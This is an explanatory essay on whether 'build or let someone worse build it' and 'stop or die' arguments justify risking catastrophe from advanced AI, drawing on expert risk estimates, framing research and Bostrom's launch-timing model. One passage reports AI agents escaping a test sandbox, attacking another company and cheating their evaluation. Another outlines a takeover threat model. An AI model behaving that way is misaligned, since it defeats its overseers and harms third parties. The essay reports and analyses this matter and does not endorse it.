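# Two-option arguments for building advanced AI, and whether they justify imposing risk on others

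## Background: the two-option arguments for building advanced AI

People who build or fund advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often defend the work as the better of two options. They argue that if they held back, people would go on dying of old age and disease, or a less careful company would build the same system, or China would build it first. Many people who want the work halted argue in the same form, saying that the alternative to halting is human extinction. Both sides use a binary framing, which presents a decision as a choice between exactly two options. Some decisions do come down to two options, but a binary framing can also make a risky choice look better than it is by leaving out another option that is open and worth considering.

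Some of the people who build AI think it could kill everyone. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned in protest. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The companies were still developing AI at full speed while asking for regulation or a global pause.

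Developers keep building advanced AI partly because few people in the industry believe they can stop alone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the position as a trap, in which whoever stops leaves the field to the developers who worry least. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, lists this reasoning alongside commercial incentives and a confident company culture, and warns that explaining what the builders do does not automatically excuse it. The two-option arguments are meant to show that building advanced AI is justified.

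### What the builders fear

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the few companies that develop it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, though Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that some experts mean a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a lower threshold. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes of "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

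An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than the ones its developers or users intended. In a small-scale example from July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to cheat it, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

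Getting from an incident like this to the end of humanity takes a longer argument, which Häggström builds from three claims. First, it is possible to make a machine vastly better than humans at the skills that matter for taking over the world. Second, developers could make one fairly soon. Third, unless they align it, its goals may differ from theirs, and it may put those goals ahead of human welfare. For the third claim he relies on two older ideas: that a highly intelligent system could have almost any ultimate goal, and that almost any ultimate goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. He also cites laboratory findings of misaligned behaviour that developers had tried to remove. He thinks the claim about timing is the most open to reasonable debate. Much of that debate concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better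 AI systems. Hubinger worries about superintelligence that arises this way. Open's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that he considers the risk from current models low.

Here, catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The definition includes both because loss of control could lead to extinction. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it without more robust alignment, after which "most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Humans could lose control without a sudden revolt by AI systems. People already let AI agents answer their email and negotiate their contracts. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger,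 who runs a nonprofit on AI risk, says that society hands over more power as it automates more of its work.

### Four framings

Four binary framings recur in the debate about whether to go on.

- Build it or die anyway. Everyone now alive will die without radical progress in medicine, and superintelligence might deliver that progress, so even a large risk could be worth running. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has turned this comparison into a mathematical model.
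- Build it or let someone worse build it. This is the replacement argument: holding back is pointless or even harmful, because someone less careful would make the same thing.
- Win or lose to China. This is the race argument: a state must develop AI fast because a rival will otherwise dominate it.
- Stop or die. If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone dies, so the only alternative to extinction is to halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

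The race argument and the call to halt draw opposite conclusions from similar forecasts. Amadori and colleagues sorted expert statements into three doctrines. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence within years and think its operators will control it, so the first state to have it could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely share the forecast of rapid progress but expect no one to keep control. The two groups' disagreement over whether to race or halt therefore depends on one technical question, whether developers can learn to control such a system before they build it. A third group expects AI to take over much human work without upsetting the military balance or causing human extinction, and so has little reason to accept either argument.

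### The argument they share

The three framings that favour building have a common structure:

1. Only two options are open: to build, or to accept the alternative.
2. The alternative is worse.
3. Taking the better of two options is permissible even if it endangers people who have not agreed.
4. So building is permissible.

The argument is logically valid, so anyone who accepts the first three steps must accept the fourth. Critics therefore have to reject at least one of those three, and they differ on which.

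Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rejects (1) as the companies apply it to themselves. According to SMARTmania, he told Reuters that they overstate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. Anyone who holds the extinction doctrine will instead attack (2) in the race argument, because if nobody can control superintelligence, losing the race to build it is no worse than winning. Häggström's complaint bears on (3). He observes that the chief executives have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking, and he thinks that going ahead without democratic consent is on the face of it unjust.

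Someone who rejects (1) disputes what is feasible, and may well agree that building would be right if there were no third option. A critic who accepts (1) but rejects (3) is making a moral claim, and will object to building even in a forced choice, a decision in which the chooser truly has only two options. Evidence that a treaty is unworkable would therefore answer the first critic but not the second. Defenders of building tend to focus on (1) and (2), where there are facts to argue over, and often leave (3) unstated. Premise (3) also has the most room for adjustment. A more cautious version would permit endangering others only when the alternative is considerably worse, and defenders would then have to show a considerable difference in (2).

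Calls to halt AI have the same form, with "halting" in place of "building". They also need (3), because halting can harm people who never agreed to it. Patients might die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, and enforcement might be violent. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that countries that break limits on computing power should face air strikes on their data centres, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

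### Who is choosing

Whether premise (1) is true depends on whose options it describes. A researcher, a company, a state and humanity as a whole each have a different option set, meaning all the courses of action open to them at a given time.

A researcher can stay, leave or speak out, but can hardly stop the industry alone. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has said that he would quit if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. People who agree about the danger can reasonably make either choice, since each depends on what one person can change. A company can do much more, such as declining to train a model, keeping one unreleased, or lobbying for rules that bind its competitors. A state can impose such rules at home and negotiate with other states over rules abroad. Humanity as a whole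 has the most options, but no body can choose on its behalf. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty and accepts that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

Who is choosing also determines the baseline, which is what would happen if the chooser did not take the proposed action. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe from its own system at 10 percent, and believes that a careless rival would otherwise build the same system first, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. By the company's estimate, building the system lowers the risk by five percentage points. But a group of governments able to bind both companies could forbid the system, which would bring the chance of catastrophe from it close to zero. Compared with forbidding it, allowing it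 adds about ten points. The company's reasoning may therefore be sound for the company and still give the governments no reason to let it proceed.

"We cannot stop this" is a weaker claim than "this cannot be stopped", but it is easy to move from the first to the second. Amodei calls the passage humanity is entering "both turbulent and inevitable", and a reader who accepts the word "inevitable" accepts (1) for every chooser. His own position is less fatalistic than the word suggests. In the same essay he allows for much stronger government action if there is firmer evidence of danger, and in September 2026 he called for slower development.

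### How likely the experts think catastrophe is

Insiders' estimates of the risk run from about one in ten to well over one in two. Nanda puts it at 10 percent or more, a figure he finds absurdly high. Irving compares the odds of human extinction to a coin toss, without giving a timeframe. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the risk at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure applies only if nobody intervenes, so it cannot show that there is no alternative. In 2025, Amodei estimated a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a broader and vaguer outcome than extinction. Christiano gives no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible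 loss of control very soon.

There are reasons to discount these figures. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed Nanda and Irving as part of a series. It found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety team members are over-represented. Critics suspect the companies of using such figures to advertise the power of their products, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another interviewee, encourages viewers to be suspicious because a lab pays her.

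Marketing cannot fully explain the leading companies' risk estimates, because researchers outside those companies give similar numbers. The main evidence is a survey of researchers who had published at top AI venues, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. They answered in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. They gave a median chance of 10 percent to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The mean was about 18 percent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, reports that only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and that staff of frontier companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The low response rate could bias the result in either direction. The answers also predate nearly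 two years of fast progress.

The estimates vary widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the respondents gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found the same split when it polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers put the risk by 2050 at 60 to 80 percent, others called it low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found the field, told the BBC in September 2026 that 10 percent within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that nobody knows how to estimate it.

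Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3 percent named a threat to human existence. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation all came up far more often. This is limited evidence against the high estimates, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more, day to day, about fraud or jobs. But it does show that the insiders' preoccupation with extinction is not typical of the profession.

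None of these figures comes from observed frequencies, because nothing comparable has happened before. Also, (2) compares two risks, and most of the figures estimate only the probability of catastrophe if companies build superintelligence, not the baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer to a comparison. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median answer was 10 percent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, and 2 percent if it is still only a capable assistant by then. This event is less extreme than extinction, and a world with slow progress might be safer for other reasons too. The panel also compared two speeds of progress for the whole world, so its answers don't show how much the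 risk would change if a single company or country held back.

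## When a choice between two options is false, and how it changes the risks people accept

A false dilemma presents two options and leaves out another that is open and worth considering. An option is open if the chooser could take it, or at least try to. It is worth considering if it might turn out better than the two on offer, even after accounting for what would be lost by trying and failing. Mentioning only two options therefore need not mislead anyone if all the others are closed or plainly worse, because the chooser loses nothing by ignoring them.

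Some pairs of options cover every possibility, such as training a given model or not training it. "Build it or die of old age" leaves possibilities out because it attaches a single result to not building. A society that does not build superintelligence this decade could build it later, build it more slowly, or develop narrower systems for medical research. If the second option is simply "not building", the first premise of the shared argument, that only two options are open, is easy to defend. But the second premise becomes harder to defend, because building then has to be better than the best way of not building.

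Leaving out an option can make a worse course look like the best one. Suppose two governments both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, and a race to falling behind alone. If each considers only racing and falling behind, both will race. Each has chosen correctly between the options it considered, but both end up with an outcome they like less than a joint slowdown. Their mistake was to leave out the slowdown, provided it was really open to them. It might not have been, since each government may also hope to race while the other slows down.

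Daniel Colson directs the AI Policy Institute, which polled 1,040 Americans. He told TIME that people do not regard stopping AI development as an option but think it risky to give the industry free rein. When the pollsters add a third option, development with guardrails, people overwhelmingly choose it. But "guardrails" is an attractive word that doesn't convey any downsides, and respondents might like this option less if they knew them.

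### Two camps, and one inevitable future

Commentators often use "false binary" in AI to mean the habit of sorting people into two camps, rather than a false choice between two options. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace this habit through the reaction to a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers working on the harms of AI attacked it for dwelling on speculative dangers while companies were already doing damage. Observers came to speak of an "ethics" camp worried about present harms and an "alignment" camp worried about losing control of future systems. Bristow and his co-authors reply that the camps overlap, disagree internally and support many of the same policies.

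That claim is about people's opinions, while a false dilemma is about the actions open to someone making a choice. Someone could accept that opinions on AI vary widely and still think that a particular government has only two options. But the two mistakes can reinforce each other. Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting people into opposed groups leaves less room for positions that cut across them, and a policy that belongs to neither group may then have no one to propose it. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, similarly argues that warnings of extinction have narrowed the policy debate to two poles, acceleration and deceleration.

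The claim that advanced AI is inevitable leaves only one future, so it is not itself a binary framing, but it often leads to one. If somebody is certain to build superintelligence, then "nobody builds it" is no longer an option, and the remaining question is whether "we" or "they" will build it. The AI Now Institute finds this reasoning in talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of task. It says companies suggest that if one of them does not achieve AGI another will, which gives governments an excuse to do nothing. The institute also doubted that AGI was near, and progress since then has weakened that doubt. But its criticism of inevitability does not depend on that doubt, because people could decline to build a technology even if it is close.

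Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal add a political objection in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They argue that people who think AI cannot be stopped find it hard even to ask whether anyone wants it, and that democratic debate then becomes a performance.

The critics have some historical support. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, the blogger natezsharpe lists cases in which states or scientists held back from a dangerous technology, including the ban on biological weapons, the treaty that kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, the norm against human cloning, and the pause that geneticists imposed on some of their own experiments in the 1970s. He acknowledges that these precedents are imperfect. The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests moved testing underground and did not stop the arms race. Satellites carrying nuclear weapons are also relatively easy to detect, while dangerous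 AI can use the same chips and data as harmless AI. Far more money may be at stake in AGI than in any of the earlier cases. His examples show that states sometimes hold back, but not that they are likely to do so with AI.

A defender of building advanced AI can say that its arrival is "very probable, given the incentives" rather than "inevitable". This position is more reasonable, but a forecast of what others will do doesn't settle what a particular decision-maker should do.

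### Four tests for a two-option claim

**For whom are there two options?** Option sets differ, so a speaker who says "we have two choices" should say who "we" are. Choosers who each see only two options may also have better ones in combination. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, showed how easily people miss this even when they make both choices themselves. They asked 150 people to make two decisions:

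- a sure gain of \$240, or a 25 percent chance of gaining \$1,000;
- a sure loss of \$750, or a 75 percent chance of losing \$1,000.

Seventy-three percent of people chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Only 3 percent chose the opposite pair, which leaves a person \$10 better off whichever way the gamble goes. When the psychologists combined the options in each pair and showed the totals to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. Two rival companies or governments have a harder task, because each must also trust the other to carry out its half of the combination.

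Which options are available depends on when the decision is due. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate is no use to a government that must decide this month, but it may be the best option for a decision due in 2030. An option that is closed today can also reopen if a smaller step delays the decision. So a defender who appeals to urgency needs to state the deadline and its source. Some deadlines are real, such as a rival's launch date, but others come from the people who want a quick decision. In *Surprising but true*, Nutt (1999) interviewed managers about how they made decisions and found that they favoured speed even when there was no real time pressure.

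Someone choosing between two options can ignore a third option that is impossible. If the third option is only unlikely to work, its value depends on how much it would achieve if it succeeded and what would be lost if it failed.

**Did the speaker help close the other option?** A company that lobbies against binding rules cannot cite their absence as a simple fact about the world, because it could stop lobbying. Governments can also close options. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, US policy circles adopted the idea that AGI was imminent and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. This idea became a strategy of holding China back by restricting its access to chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race rationale weakens the momentum for international coordination. If so,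 a government that acts on the belief that cooperation is hopeless makes cooperation less likely. Cooperation may really be unavailable by the time the government makes its argument, but the government might be able to reopen that option by acting differently. Whether people who helped create a dilemma may still appeal to it is a separate moral question.

### Why an unlikely option can still be worth trying

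To illustrate the third test, suppose that racing to build superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, while a coordinated slowdown would carry a 10 percent risk. Suppose also that a failed attempt at a slowdown would carry a 22 percent risk, because the attempt takes time and lets less careful developers catch up.

Let *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds. The overall risk from trying is then

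10*p* + 22(1 − *p*) = 22 − 12*p* percent.

The overall risk is below 20 percent whenever *p* is greater than one in six. At a 30 percent chance of success, the attempt would probably fail but would still reduce the overall risk to 18.4 percent. At a 10 percent chance, it would raise the risk to 20.8 percent, and racing would be safer.

The threshold depends on two quantities. One is the cost of failure, here 2 percentage points. The other is the gain from success, here 10 points. Trying is better when its chance of success exceeds the cost divided by the sum of the cost and the gain. Different assumptions move the threshold a long way:

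| Assumption | Risk if the slowdown succeeds | Risk if the attempt fails | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 22% | More than 1 in 6 |
| Failure costs nothing | 10% | 20% | Any chance at all |
| Failure is costly | 10% | 30% | More than 1 in 2 |
| A slowdown helps only a little | 18% | 22% | More than 1 in 2 |

Critics of the two-option arguments have this sort of calculation in mind when they say that an unlikely option still counts. The fact that a slowdown would probably fail is not enough to exclude it. A defender must show that its chance of success is below the threshold, and can do so by arguing that success is very unlikely, that failure would do great harm, or that a slowdown would achieve little. All three arguments are respectable, but each needs its own evidence.

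Defenders may object that catastrophe is not the only bad outcome, since a failed attempt to negotiate could also leave a hostile rival in charge. The calculation can include this if defenders say how bad the rival's victory would be compared with catastrophe. The worse it would be, the more harm failure would do and the higher the threshold would be. Critics can reply that a government may be able to keep building while it negotiates, which would reduce the harm from failure.

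People's estimates of how likely such cooperation is can shift with what they have just read. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot study with 42 participants, people put the chance of a robust mutual pause by the United States and China at 13 percent, but at 19 percent when given a scenario of national conflict over AI. The threshold in the invented example, one in six, lies between these figures, so a shift of six points would have been enough to reverse the decision. The pilot is far too small to be strong evidence, and its participants estimated the chance that a pause would ever happen, while the calculation needs the chance that a serious attempt would succeed.

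### Certain losses and missing alternatives

The two-option arguments for building describe the alternative as a loss, whether that is everyone dying of old age or China winning. Psychologists have good evidence that people take more risks when they see outcomes as losses. In their best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 28 percent chose the gamble. A second group of 155 saw the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time 78 percent chose the gamble.

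The psychologists explain the reversal by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each further loss hurts less than the one before. Losing 600 lives does not feel one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so people will risk the larger loss for a chance of losing no one. A listener who is told "Everyone now alive will die" may see not building as the certain loss. "Most people alive today can expect decades more of life" describes much the same situation, but presents those decades as something the listener already has and could lose by gambling.

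This effect has held up well. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* contains answers to the disease problem from 42 countries. Of the respondents, 34 percent chose the gamble when they read about lives saved, compared with 63 percent when they read about deaths. In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, Kühberger (2023) estimates the typical effect at about 0.6 standard deviations, which is moderate. He also describes a set of experiments that replaced human lives with money, animals or crops and varied the probabilities. The average gap between the two descriptions was 26 percentage points, about half the original gap.

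We can learn only a limited amount about AI from this. The two disease programmes lead to the same expected number of deaths, so any difference in the answers must come from the description. Building superintelligence and not building it have different consequences, and it can be rational to respond to a message that draws attention to one of them. Kühberger found only weak evidence that messages persuade better when they stress losses instead of gains, with effects of about 0.1 standard deviations. He also reports that the framing effect disappeared in an experiment where James Druckman described the sure option in full, as 200 people saved and 400 dead. It is not clear whether the extra wording or the extra number was responsible, but the result suggests a simple precaution for anyone weighing a two-option argument, which is to state what each option would save as well as what it would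 lose.

Tversky and Kahneman found another effect that bears more directly on claims of inevitability. Most people preferred a 10 percent chance of losing 75 lives to an 8 percent chance of losing 100. The psychologists then described the same choice in two stages. There was a 10 percent chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and if it did, the options were a sure loss of 75 lives or an 80 percent chance of losing 100. Now people preferred the 80 percent chance of losing 100. They chose as if the virus were certain to carry the disease, which made the loss of 75 lives seem certain too. "Superintelligence is coming, so who should build it?" has the same two-stage form and may lead people to treat an uncertain first stage as settled.

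None of these experiments left an option out, but consumer research comes closer to that. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, asked 150 students whether they would buy a DVD for \$14.99. When the alternative was "not buy", 75 percent said they would buy it, compared with 55 percent when the alternative was to keep the \$14.99 for other purchases. The second wording added no information, since anyone who does not buy the DVD keeps the money, but many students had apparently not thought of that.

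The same thing happened with real money. Frederick and colleagues paid 88 students \$10 and had them buy one of two mugs. The share choosing the cheaper mug rose from 40 to 60 percent when its description mentioned the cash left over. Thinking harder did not help much. In a study of 235 students choosing between stereos, half first listed every advantage and disadvantage, and the reminder about leftover money still made a clear difference. The students evidently focused on the options they were shown.

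Later studies confirm the effect but find it smaller. *Evidence for Opportunity Cost Neglect in the Poor* reports five experiments in which 63 percent of participants would buy without the reminder and 48 percent with it. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, combined 39 experiments with about 14,000 observations and found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, which fell to 0.16 when they excluded the original studies, which were outliers. Some of the experiments concerned public policy, such as whether to fund a new healthcare programme, and their effect did not differ significantly from the effect in shopping experiments.

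These results suggest that "do not build superintelligence" will attract less support than "do not build superintelligence, and spend the money on narrower systems for medicine", because people who hear only the first may not think of other uses for the money. This is an inference, and a small average effect in decisions about mugs and DVDs is weak evidence for it.

Organisations also tend to consider too few options, as Nutt found when he studied 356 decisions by senior managers in the United States and Canada. Many decisions are "whether or not" decisions, in which a manager considers only whether to adopt a single proposal. The managers developed more than one option in fewer than 20 percent of cases. Those decisions succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the rest. In one case, an air-conditioning company spent eight years trying to develop a part for a solar heat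 pump. The chief executive never looked for a design without that part, or for another way to heat homes efficiently, and dropped the project only when energy prices fell.

Popular accounts make stronger claims. In *Making great decisions* (2015), the management writer Chip Heath describes a technology firm whose leaders looked back on their decisions after ten years and rated six times as many as great successes when the team had considered two alternatives. Nutt's figures are more reliable, but they also have weaknesses. He mainly measured success by whether the organisation was still using the decision two years later, so a completed merger counted as a success regardless of its effect on the business. He relied on interviews with the people involved. He also did not randomly assign managers to consider more options, and managers who look for alternatives may also be better at carrying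 out decisions.

### Changing the wording of questions about AI

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from January 2019, describes an experiment in which Americans read different messages about an AI arms race with China. They then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should cooperate with China. Most of the messages made little difference, and people tended to agree with both statements to a similar degree. One message made them more likely to see the statements as mutually exclusive and reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent.

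This complicates the usual criticism of binary framings. By default, the respondents did not think they had to choose between competing and cooperating. Once they believed they had to choose, they became less keen on competing. A two-option framing can therefore make people more cautious, depending on what they believe they would have to give up.

In March 2025, Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered American voters about AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if those rules made American companies less competitive. A majority in the same survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China down. Anyone who quoted only one of these answers could present the public as choosing safety over winning, or the reverse.

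Even small changes in wording may matter. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 58 to 61 percent of respondents supported a pause in AI development, depending on the framing. According to the Jamestown Foundation, support was 51 percent in a poll by the research group Rethink Priorities, which said that "some" technology leaders had called for the pause, where YouGov had said "more than 1,000". Different organisations ran the two polls, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) provides cleaner evidence from a preregistered experiment that assigned messages to 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating AI.

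*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked respondents to rate separate statements from 1 to 7, some about slowing AI down and others about banning particular kinds of it. A person could therefore support a slowdown and oppose a ban, a position that a question with only two options would have hidden.

None of these studies tested whether adding or removing a third option changes how much risk of catastrophe people accept. The link between binary framings and risky decisions about AI is therefore an inference from the older research on diseases, shopping and management. The inference is even weaker for the executives and officials who make these decisions, because they know far more about their options than survey respondents do and may be more committed to one option.

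### When two options are enough

No one can consider every possible course of action, so defenders of the two-option arguments can fairly say that somebody has to shorten the list. A legislature votes for or against a bill, and a board approves or rejects a training run. Nutt's results also give the defenders some support. The managers he studied usually went wrong by considering a single proposal, so a leader who compares two developed plans already does better than most of them.

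Kühberger argues that researchers have been too quick to call framing effects irrational, and that the effects show how well human judgement adapts to its circumstances. People go beyond the literal words and infer what is relevant. By the same reasoning, a listener who hears an expert mention only two options may sensibly conclude that the expert has ruled out the others. That conclusion is safe only if the expert has examined the others and has no strong interest in the answer. AI companies have such an interest, so their listeners have more reason to ask how the companies arrived at those two options.

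Critics can make the opposite mistake and overrate the option left out. Maguire and colleagues discuss research suggesting that people under outside constraints may exaggerate the benefits of what they have to give up. A slowdown can look better than the race because nobody has negotiated one yet, so its loopholes and cheating have not appeared, while the race's problems are already visible. Critics should therefore be able to meet the four tests too, by saying who would act, by when, and how likely they would be to succeed.

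Some choices are forced, including some that were not forced earlier. If a rival is weeks from completing a dangerous system and refuses to talk, a government may have only two options left, both bad, even though it had five a few years before.

The case for halting AI can fail the tests as well. "Stop or die" leaves out the possibility of stopping later. natezsharpe, who is sympathetic to the campaigners, thought when he wrote that pausing all frontier development was neither feasible nor quite warranted. He drew partly on the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that a pause achieves more the closer it comes to AGI, and that a pause that achieves nothing would make the next call for one less credible. natezsharpe suggests that countries agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a joint pause. Supporters of an immediate halt can reply, as he concedes, that waiting makes a pause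 easier to break, since a country or company that is nearly finished needs only a little time to defect.

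## Build superintelligence or die anyway: Bostrom's comparison and its critics

Bostrom, a philosopher who spent years warning about the dangers of superintelligence, makes the most detailed case for building it even at high risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he estimates how long people now alive could expect to live with and without it, and concludes that even a large chance of human extinction is often worth accepting. His first model compares only launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He then adds the option of launching later, which changes the answer in many of the riskier cases.

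### No safe baseline

Opponents of superintelligence often ask how anyone could expose the whole species to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. Bostrom replies that they are comparing this risk with a safe world that does not exist. About 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes, and powerful technologies other than AI may also threaten civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

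Bostrom is right that a fair comparison has to include the deaths that would happen without superintelligence. But he uses "everyone dies" in a different sense from Yudkowsky and Soares. They mean that everyone dies at about the same time and nobody comes after them. Bostrom means that the people now alive die one by one over the next century, while others are born and grow up. His calculation accounts for how early people die but leaves out whether humanity continues.

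Several writers, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, have likened building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, because a roulette player can stay healthy by not playing. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill the patient at once, but it could also give them many healthy years. The right choice depends on how much risk the patient can tolerate, how much they value later years, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

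The surgery comparison corrects a fault in the roulette comparison, but it is also flawed, because a heart operation endangers one sick person who can refuse it, while launching superintelligence would endanger eight billion people, many of them young and healthy. Whether they have consented is a separate question.

### The 97 percent limit

Bostrom's first model uses only two numbers. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At a constant risk, life expectancy is one divided by the yearly risk, or about 1,400 years.

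Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching it then gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching it gives them 40. Launching is better for life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

If success added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If each of those 60 years were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

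Bostrom later said he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. Halving it to 700 years lowers the limit only to 94 percent, and two other assumptions matter more than the exact figure.

The comparison assumes that everybody benefits. When Bostrom posted a version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the internet forum LessWrong, one commenter asked what would happen if only billionaires got the treatments. If one person in a hundred lived for 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, average life expectancy after success would be 53.6 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would fall to about 25 percent. Even that limit is too high, because 99 people in 100 would be risking their lives for no gain.

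The other assumption is that failure means death and nothing worse. Another reader suggested that a few powerful people might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. An outcome worse than death would count as less than zero years of life, which would lower the limit. Bostrom's risk figure also covers only extinction, so a permanent loss of human control that left people alive would not count as a failure in his model.

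### From whether to launch to when

Bostrom himself moves beyond the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Developers could also wait while safety research lowers the risk, although people would go on dying in the meantime. In his next model, he looks for the best time to launch. For simplicity, he treats the launch as a single event, though companies would more likely release such a system in stages.

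Let *m* be the yearly death rate before launch and *p* the risk of extinction at launch. If the launch comes after *t* years, people now alive can expect to live for

(1 − e^(−*mt*)) / *m* + e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years.

The first part is the time they can expect to live during the wait. The second is their chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that success would bring.

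As an illustration, suppose that the yearly death rate is 1/40, that launching today would carry a 50 percent risk, and that safety research reduces this risk by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formula gives these results:

| Launch | Chance of living to see it | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 40 |
| Now | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| In 5 years | 88% | 30% | 880 |
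| In 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 910 |
| In 20 years | 61% | 6% | 810 |
| In 40 years | 37% | Under 1% | 540 |

A person who considers only "now" and "never" should launch now, since that gives 700 years of expected life, compared with 40 for never launching. But waiting 9.4 years adds about 210 years of expected life and cuts the risk of extinction by more than half. Any delay shorter than about 28 years is better than launching immediately.

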